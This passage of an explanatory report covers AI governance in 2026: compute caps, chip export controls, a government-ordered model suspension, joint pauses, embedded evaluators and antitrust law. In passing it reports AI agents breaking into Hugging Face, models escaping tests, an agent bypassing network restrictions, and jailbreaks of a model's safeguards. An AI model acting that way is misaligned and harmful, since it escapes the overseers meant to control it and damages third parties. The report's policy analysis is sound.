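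A larger Chinese chip industry would make a compute cap harder to verify, because inspectors would need China's permission to count the chips at SMIC's factories. Even at Huawei's present output, China could be far behind in total compute and still hide enough chips to break an agreement. Huawei is expected to make 880,000 H100-equivalents this year. If China hid 5% of them, those 44,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the MIRI limit in about 16 hours and repeat Grok 4's training run in eleven months.

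The controls on chipmaking tools make a compute limit easier to verify, because inspectors don't have to find chips that China can't make. The controls on finished chips probably make it harder, because they push buyers towards Huawei and towards smugglers, who try not to leave records. The November rule may also push companies that now rent chips in these directions. Rented chips are the part of China's compute that foreigners can count most easily, because the operators are abroad and have business records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which are among the first things an inspector would ask for. If Chinese customers leave Malaysia for secret or domestic data centres, those records will cover less of China's compute.

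With a later agreement in mind, the case for restricting chipmaking tools is therefore stronger than the case for restricting rental. A licence to rent could even require the customer to report large training runs. The November rule allows licences but is designed to reduce China's access, and nothing published so far suggests that BIS will use licences to require such reports.

#### Chips in exchange for limits

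Export controls could also help negotiations if the United States offered to relax them in return for Chinese limits on AI. Neither government has publicly proposed this. When Trump allowed H200 sales, he asked for a 25% payment but didn't ask China to restrain its AI development. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. Fudan University's researchers call chip sales a test of sincerity but don't suggest what China might give up in return.

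Such an exchange would be hard to arrange. Selling chips to China would increase its compute at the start of an agreement meant to limit it, so the United States would want inspectors in place first. It would also have to offer something Beijing wanted. After the H200, that would probably mean Blackwell or newer chips, which the Trump administration refused to license even when Nvidia asked, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

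## The argument that governments are poor partners

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to limit its own compute. Some people who want AI development to slow down think governments are the wrong place to start, because a few companies build nearly all of the most advanced models and their leaders could simply talk to one another.

### The case for starting with the labs

Jade Leung, then at the University of Oxford, argued in a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, that states were badly placed to lead while the rules for AI were still taking shape. She accepted the usual reasons for relying on them: only states have legitimate political authority, only they can pass laws, and it is their job to provide public goods.

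Leung argued that laws tend to treat a technology as fixed, so they go out of date when it changes quickly. Governments also know too little about AI to judge where it is heading, so they either restrict it early out of fear or do too little too late. Their authority also stops at their borders. AI labs, by contrast, see new results first, employ the experts, and already hire and sell all over the world.

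Her argument applies even to companies that care only about profit. Clumsy regulation is expensive, so they have reason to set sensible standards before a government imposes worse ones. Scandals also drive away customers and staff, and companies need a functioning world to sell to.

Other critics add that governments change policy when new leaders take office, so nobody can rely on their promises beyond the next election. They also argue that the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, each want to win the AI race. If Leung and these critics are right, a deal between the two countries would come late, rest on a poor understanding of AI, and last only until one side changed its leader or saw a chance to get ahead.

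Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, offers the boldest version of the alternative in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). She notes that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race say that AI is a huge and imminent danger to humanity (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). She suggests that if these four agreed to pause, the pause would happen. She argues that they are rich, powerful and clever, and that one of them has won a world team championship in Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She thinks they could probably win over the other people needed and work out how to check on each other.

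Grace's post is a few paragraphs of questions and doesn't contain a plan. She also counts the leader of China among the people who would have to agree, and suggests that the chief executives call him, so her route involves at least one government. Leung similarly said that labs were not sufficient, because they can't pass laws and often need outsiders to monitor them. She claimed only that labs should lead.

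### Speed and expertise

Britain is the best counterexample to the claim that governments are slow and ignorant. It announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute, which describes itself as a "startup in the government", has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before their release.

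One of the experts it hired was Leung. She led OpenAI's governance team before joining the institute as chief technology officer, and she became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025 (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). Her career shows that a government can hire the kind of expertise she said governments lacked, though it doesn't show that she was wrong in 2018.

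The British government has also responded to this year's incidents fairly quickly for a government. In October it promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). These commitments came about three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although the unit still has to hire people and start work.

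But the UK's AI Security Institute has limited power, despite its expertise. Its yearly funding is less than a fifth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, and it depends on companies for early access to their models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. If it criticised a company too harshly, it might get access to the next model later, or not at all. A law requiring access, which only a government could pass, would solve this problem.

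Leung's point about outdated laws is strongest against detailed technical rules, such as a FLOP limit that has to fall as algorithms improve. One critic of her talk replied that modern regulation often works differently. A government can set broad aims and let expert regulators fill in the details, require a company to show that its precautions are adequate, or make named executives legally responsible for safety. The critic cited Britain's regulators of fertility treatment and nuclear power. A duty to prove that a new model is safe does not go out of date whenever labs change how they train models, though the regulator needs enough expertise to judge the proof.

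### The June 2026 suspension

The US government showed that it could act quickly when, on 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without US permission. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern behind it.

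Fable is a version of Mythos for the general public, with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon had told the government about a way around those safeguards. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

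On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. In return, Anthropic promised to let the authorities test future models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result "a fragile truce".

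This episode is poor evidence that governments are slow. Anthropic had released Fable that same week, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The government took it offline with one letter and no new law. No lab could have done that to another lab, and even a company as large as Amazon took its concern to the government.

The suspension does support some of the other complaints. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but the government withdrew the model only days later. The tests may have missed something serious, or officials may have overreacted to something minor, but in either case the process worked badly. The order also treated every foreigner as a risk. Read literally, it covered the foreign staff of the British institute, which had also helped test Fable. *US govt lifts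 export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) adds that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model at all.

Anthropic still supported a role for government after the order. Two days before the order, it had asked for the US government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. In its response, it repeated that request but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but said that such arrangements shouldn't become the long-term default.

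A Chinese official considering a compute agreement could conclude from June that the US government can make an American lab stop within hours, and that it can also change its mind within 18 days, without an election.

### Borders, elections and the race

Governments have often failed to coordinate across borders. A frequent example in online debates about AI is research that makes viruses more infectious or deadly. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and many suspect it escaped from a laboratory, yet governments have not agreed to ban such research internationally. The argument is that if a pandemic didn't persuade governments to agree on a ban, they won't agree to restrict AI, which is far more profitable.

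This is a fair warning, but the comparison has limits. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether research caused the pandemic, so governments that did nothing could say there was nothing to fix. A small laboratory can also do dangerous work on viruses, whereas a frontier training run needs a very large data centre. The US government did stop funding some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for the most dangerous ones. But those measures covered only research that the United States paid for, which is Leung's complaint about borders.

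Virologists didn't manage a lasting ban either. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers voluntarily paused experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They ended the pause themselves a year later.

The complaint about elections applies mostly to the United States. In October 2023, Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. The talks with China lapsed at about the same time. But some commitments last longer. Britain's AI institute survived a change of governing party in 2024, and New START formally remained in force through three changes of party in the White House. Both had a firmer basis than a presidential order, which the next president can revoke alone.

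Companies can change direction even faster, and a chief executive's promise is worth little if he can suddenly lose his job. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back in charge within five days.

Governments also want to win, and people who distrust them often point to the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that nuclear weapons might be possible, and Roosevelt's government built the bomb rather than seeking a worldwide ban. On this view, lab leaders who convince politicians that AI is enormously powerful may get a national AI project instead of a limit. However, Roosevelt did roughly what Einstein and Szilard wanted. Einstein's letter had asked for faster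 American research because the two men feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

Even so, a government's desire to win is a weak reason to prefer the labs, because the labs themselves are racing. Amodei has called for a slower pace while his company, Anthropic, prepares to sell shares to the public. A government at least has other responsibilities that could outweigh its wish to win, such as keeping hospitals and power grids running.

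### Whether lab leaders could deliver a pause

Grace's proposal assumes that Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk control their companies. One commenter replying to *An easy coordination problem* says that the first three get their power from investors or parent companies, who support them on the understanding that they will keep making progress. According to the commenter, Musk owns more of his company and could probably stop it for a while, but he also needs investors who expect growth. Another commenter says that companies are partly autonomous and that chief executives control them less than they like people to think.

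The leaders may also want different things. In one reply's example, OpenAI and Anthropic can either divide the world's resources equally or race, with a 49% chance each of getting everything and a 2% chance of destroying the world. A leader who thinks half the world is worth half as much as all of it slightly prefers to share, because 0.50 is more than 0.49, but one who thinks half is worth only 40% as much as the whole prefers to race. A leader who is sure that a rival would build an uncontrollable AI may accept much worse odds. Nobody has shown that any of the four thinks this way, but it would explain why people who fear AI keep building it.

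A third commenter thought a pause would happen only if the leaders themselves were really afraid or a public movement became strong enough to force one on them. He saw a little hope in Mythos, because it showed how capable these models were becoming.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI advise governments not to rely on lab leaders at all. Their argument appears in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and that if he succeeded, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or someone else would carry on. They want a worldwide halt, and they reject any plan that fails if a lab leader refuses.

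Yudkowsky and Soares say governments should consult people who know how to make chips, build data centres and monitor foreign compliance. A compute agreement needs these skills most, and not all the experts who have them work for frontier labs. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the labs' executives don't seem honest enough to make deals with, a judgement based partly on private dealings that readers can't check. They consider Hassabis the least bad choice if a government must consult one of these executives, but say they have little confidence in this.

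Much of their argument concerns one lab leader stopping alone. Grace imagines four stopping together, which would remove most of the competitors who could immediately take over. Meta and DeepSeek would remain, and the four would still need their investors' consent. An agreement between lab leaders could probably gain some time, but companies outside it would soon start to catch up.

### What only a state can do

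A lab that doesn't want to join an agreement can ignore it, and the other labs can't fine it or shut it down. One of Leung's own examples shows the problem. Companies that make DNA to order began voluntarily screening their customers, to avoid supplying someone who wanted to build a biological weapon. The US government followed a couple of years later with guidance in 2010, but this was also voluntary, so suppliers could still choose not to screen orders. The industry's main screening group has put its members' share of the market at about 80%, which is high for a voluntary scheme, but a terrorist would need to find only one supplier outside the group that doesn't screen.

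The example also shows that governments don't always use the powers that make them useful, but a compute agreement would require them to. American labs can't send inspectors into a Chinese data centre, and Chinese labs probably couldn't invite them without Beijing's permission. American companies that agreed with each other to slow down might also need protection from competition law.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies politics and technology, objects to letting the industry supervise itself, even when its leaders mean well. Amodei's September essay had proposed that labs give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires them, under threat of heavy fines.

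Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. By his account, Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry's investors pay the difference, the evaluators aren't independent. Karpf expects the evaluators' relationship with AI companies to resemble Arthur Andersen's with Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Arthur Andersen was Enron's auditor and failed to stop its fraud.

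Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but says his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. But Amodei's proposals go beyond self-regulation. As Karpf acknowledges, Amodei also wants the government to require testing and auditing across the industry.

The Enron comparison suggests that requiring AI companies to have outside evaluators would not by itself make the evaluators independent, a slightly different conclusion from Karpf's. American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. The trouble was that Enron chose and paid the auditor, Andersen, and in 2000 it paid the firm more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded by creating a public board to oversee auditors and banning auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. AI evaluators would need similar protection. Government inspectors would face the salary problem too.

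Leung was also asked whether labs, which nobody elects, would share the public's sense of right and wrong. She answered that it might be worth giving up some democracy for speed and better-designed rules. She admitted she didn't know what anyone could do if the labs made bad decisions. Voters or courts can sometimes correct a government's bad decisions, though they have much less power to do so in China.

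#### Two parties or ten

An agreement between two governments also has fewer parties that can break it. Suppose ten frontier companies each independently have a 95% chance of keeping a promise for a year. The chance that all ten keep it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For two governments with the same reliability, it is about 90%. Even if governments are less trustworthy than companies, their agreement would be more likely to hold as long as each government had more than about a 77% chance of keeping its promise.

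The choices aren't really independent, because a company that sees a rival cheating is more likely to cheat too. This makes the ten-party agreement look worse. On the other hand, a breach by one small company matters much less than a breach by the United States or China. The two governments would still have to control every company on their own soil, but they could replace the ten companies' promises with laws and enforce them with inspections and fines.

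The threat to resume racing also works better between two parties. If one of ten companies cheats and the other nine start racing again, they punish each other as well as the cheater.

### What scientists did before governments acted

Scientists have sometimes agreed on limits well before governments did. The best-known case is the pause on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

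In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some also required weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. The scientists went from a public warning to a set of rules in seven months, which supports Leung's claim that experts can move faster than legislators.

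The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The field was small, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded much of it. Hardly anyone was making money from the technology, and Genentech, the first major company to use it, was not founded until 1976. A biologist who waited a few months lost time and perhaps a publication, whereas a frontier AI lab that paused could lose billions of dollars in revenue and investment.

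The biologists still needed a government to enforce their rules. Berg's letter had asked the NIH to write guidelines, which the agency issued in June 1976 as a condition of its grants. The guidelines didn't bind private companies, and Congress considered several bills that would have done so but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for several months and then passed its own law in 1977. Most companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, and the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, so nobody found out whether the system could have stopped a company determined to ignore it.

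The promises scientists made to each other at the Asilomar conference did not restrain the Soviet government. Soviet biologists attended while their government was expanding its secret biological weapons programme, which came to include genetic engineering.

The Pugwash conferences are a closer precedent for contact between rival powers. They began in July 1957, when 22 scientists, including Americans, Soviets and one from China, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Participants had no authority to negotiate, so they could test ideas that would have been awkward for diplomats to raise. Some had close links to their governments. Jerome Wiesner attended before he became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Soviet participants needed official approval to go.

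At the time, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban nuclear tests. Tests in the atmosphere were easy to detect from a distance, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviets saw inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using "black boxes", sealed automatic earthquake detectors that could record tremors inside a country without foreign staff. That December, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would accept three of them and two or three inspections a year.

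The black boxes narrowed the dispute but didn't settle it. The United States wanted eight to ten inspections a year and later came down to seven. After reports of informal conversations with American representatives, Khrushchev believed that three would be enough, and he felt cheated when Kennedy asked for more. Private contact had helped produce the idea of the black boxes, but it had also given Khrushchev a false impression of what Kennedy would accept.

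The governments avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Their negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963 and finished in less than two weeks. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the others' explosions without inspections. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders nine months earlier, and Grace's commenter thinks an AI pause would need the same kind of fear. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

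Lab leaders could do more than the scientists at Pugwash because they can slow their own training runs without going through diplomats, but they also have much more to lose from slowing down. The kind of work Pugwash did best doesn't require labs to slow down. American and Chinese engineers could jointly test power meters for data centres now, much as the scientists of 1962 worked on black boxes, and agree on what a meter would reveal. Each government would still have to decide whether to let the other side install one.

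## What contact between lab leaders has achieved

AI labs have made promises about helping or waiting for one another since at least 2018, when OpenAI published its charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival and start helping it if the rival was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it has never announced that one does.

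In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that no lab could be confident the others would follow. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced xAI less than four months later.

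Anthropic previously made a firmer promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change removed the promise in close races, where it would have mattered most because labs are then most tempted to cut corners.

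### Calls to slow down in 2026

Four months later, in an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI designing and building its own successors), Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. No other lab is known to have accepted the offer on those terms.

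In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test frontier models from the whole industry. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that other AI leaders endorsed the idea. Such a body could delay the release of a model that failed its tests, but testing alone would not limit how fast labs develop new models.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to one comment published with the letter, pacing works only if it is international, and doing it badly can make things worse.

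The letter is some evidence against the view that lab leaders could settle the matter among themselves. The signatories know these companies well, and many of them could have petitioned their chief executives for a joint pause, but they asked the US government for help instead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that Beijing criticised, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. He thinks today's models are capable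 enough for them to do so, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which labs and governments need not take in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
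3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei divides the third step into levels of difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Agreed testing before release would be harder, in his view, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

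Altman called the evaluator proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety standards but needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Musk posted "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific. Hassabis's most concrete proposal was still the standards body he had suggested in July. Within a week, the heads of several rival companies were publicly in favour of a slower pace, which had never happened before. But only Altman matched Amodei's commitment to let evaluators in, which is much easier than slowing down.

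### Pauses by single companies

Some labs stopped part of their work in 2026, but each acted on its own. According to Axios, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models had broken out of tests. In late September, OpenAI paused other training and some use of its most capable models after an agent in training got past network restrictions. It also shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

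Siegler compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake. He added that the comparison fails on the main point, because the labs had made no formal agreement. Without one, OpenAI had no assurance that other labs would not overtake it if it slowed down.

These pauses followed the companies' own accidents, and nothing suggests that conversations between chief executives caused them. They were also short. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz calls the latest frontier model in his AI newsletter (*AI #197*).

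Outsiders would have found the pauses hard to check. Power meters that researchers have tested can detect training, but OpenAI stopped only some of its training, and a meter can't show which model a data centre is training. Someone inside the company could tell, which is the strongest argument for Amodei's first step.

### Whether the evaluators are in place

Anthropic began with a commercial partner, announcing on 18 September that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them.

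Accenture was an odd choice for an independent judge. It already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

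METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of frontier models, is a better candidate. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

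Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. Those in the lowest of three tiers, including SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, need approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over publication, so Anthropic seems to have conceded some of that control to METR during the negotiations.

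OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Length | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No end date announced | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture or customer data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Free discussion only with approved employees |
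| METR at OpenAI | One training run | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of finished models | No publication of results on internal models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms give OpenAI no veto, but they still let it limit what the assessors can learn from employees and publish. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can publish what an approved employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the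 employee had said.

None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages either, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The disagreement is sharper because OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak has a grievance and is not a neutral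 witness, but the published terms support his criticism.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same criticism, and notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own. Six people working for four months could do much better.

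In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements as useful work that OpenAI arranged voluntarily. But he notes that none of them covers checking whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, which Amodei had described as an evaluator's main job. By early December, Anthropic had mostly kept its promise, while OpenAI had started a pilot that fell well short of what Altman had promised.

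#### What an evaluator can change

Outside access has already let METR study how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. In a November report, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's work on research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR staff had spent several months on the study, so the team that Anthropic announced in October can't have done all of it.

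Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, such as a shortage of compute for experiments. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Anyone deciding whether the world needs a slowdown would want to see this material.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the study raised fears of an imminent catastrophe to a new high. But the published terms don't oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to slow down when evaluators find something worrying, though the evaluators can tell the public that a lab is moving too fast. Anthropic also answers to more people than it did in September, because it sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

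Labs that wanted to limit their speed would need a way to measure it. In late November OpenAI published figures for the perplexity of its models over time, asked other labs to do the same and suggested using the measure for pacing, according to *AI #196*, another issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to each of the N words (strictly, word fragments) that actually came next, its perplexity is

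exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were picking at random from ten words. If the probability rises to one in eight, perplexity falls to 8. Labs could agree to limit how much perplexity on a shared, secret set of texts falls each year.

A limit on perplexity would cover gains from better algorithms, which a FLOP cap does not. However, OpenAI's figures are for models before reinforcement learning, which now supplies much of their ability. A lab could keep its model's perplexity constant and still make its agents far better at hacking. Models also split text into different fragments, so labs would have to adjust their figures before comparing them.

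### Endorsements, pledges, pauses and agreements

These events differed widely in what they committed the companies to, though press reports have described most of them as agreement among AI leaders. A public endorsement commits a lab to nothing, so the lab can't break it. A matching pledge either copies rivals' promise or takes effect only if they act. In a unilateral pause, a lab stops some work but can restart whenever it likes. A binding agreement would let someone else enforce the lab's commitment.

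| Event | Class | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause, 2018 | Matching pledge | Never used |
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Public endorsement | No lab paused |
| Anthropic's conditional offer, June 2026 | Matching pledge | No joint pause |
| Hassabis's standards body, July | Public endorsement | Support from other AI leaders |
| Staff letter, July | Public endorsement | No agreed tools for pacing |
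| Partial stops at OpenAI and Anthropic, August and September | Unilateral pause | Weeks of delay |
| Musk's reply to Amodei, September | Public endorsement | No known commitment |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, September | Matching pledge | Mostly kept at Anthropic, partly at OpenAI |
| White House accord, September | Matching pledge | First deadlines at the end of December |

The table contains no binding agreement. The accord comes closest, because six companies made the same promises at the same time: internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. But it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on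 Thursday* (2026). None of the accord's published terms limits how fast a company may develop AI.

The accord also makes it harder to say what contact between the leaders achieved by itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. Altman made his promise more than two weeks before the accord, but OpenAI acted on it after the White House became involved. Some of this cooperation also began before both the promise and the accord. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models for a joint pilot, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

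The lab leaders most clearly deserve credit for embedded evaluators. Six evaluators had access badges about a month after an essay proposed the idea, which is faster than most governments could have managed. Embedding evaluators was the one step of Amodei's plan that each company could take alone.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

American antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies jointly limit their progress. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to show that competitors made an agreement and that it restrained trade.

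Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", which means a court condemns them without considering any justification. These include price-fixing and agreements to restrict output, such as a promise by oil companies to pump less. Felstead, a lawyer who works on AI policy, points out that a coordinated pause looks like an agreement to restrict output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

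Even if a court applied the rule of reason to a pause for safety, the labs could still lose. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code barred members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, calling it a "frontal assault" on what the Sherman Act was meant to protect. The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition is good for the public, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition in its own field was dangerous.

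The labs would have to argue something close to that. They could reply that a badly built bridge harms the people who use it, while an AI catastrophe could kill people who never bought anything from the company. Felstead thinks this difference might make a court more sympathetic. But a company's lawyers have to consider the lawsuits it could face before a court decides the question. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, customers can bring class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

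#### How the risk grows with commitment

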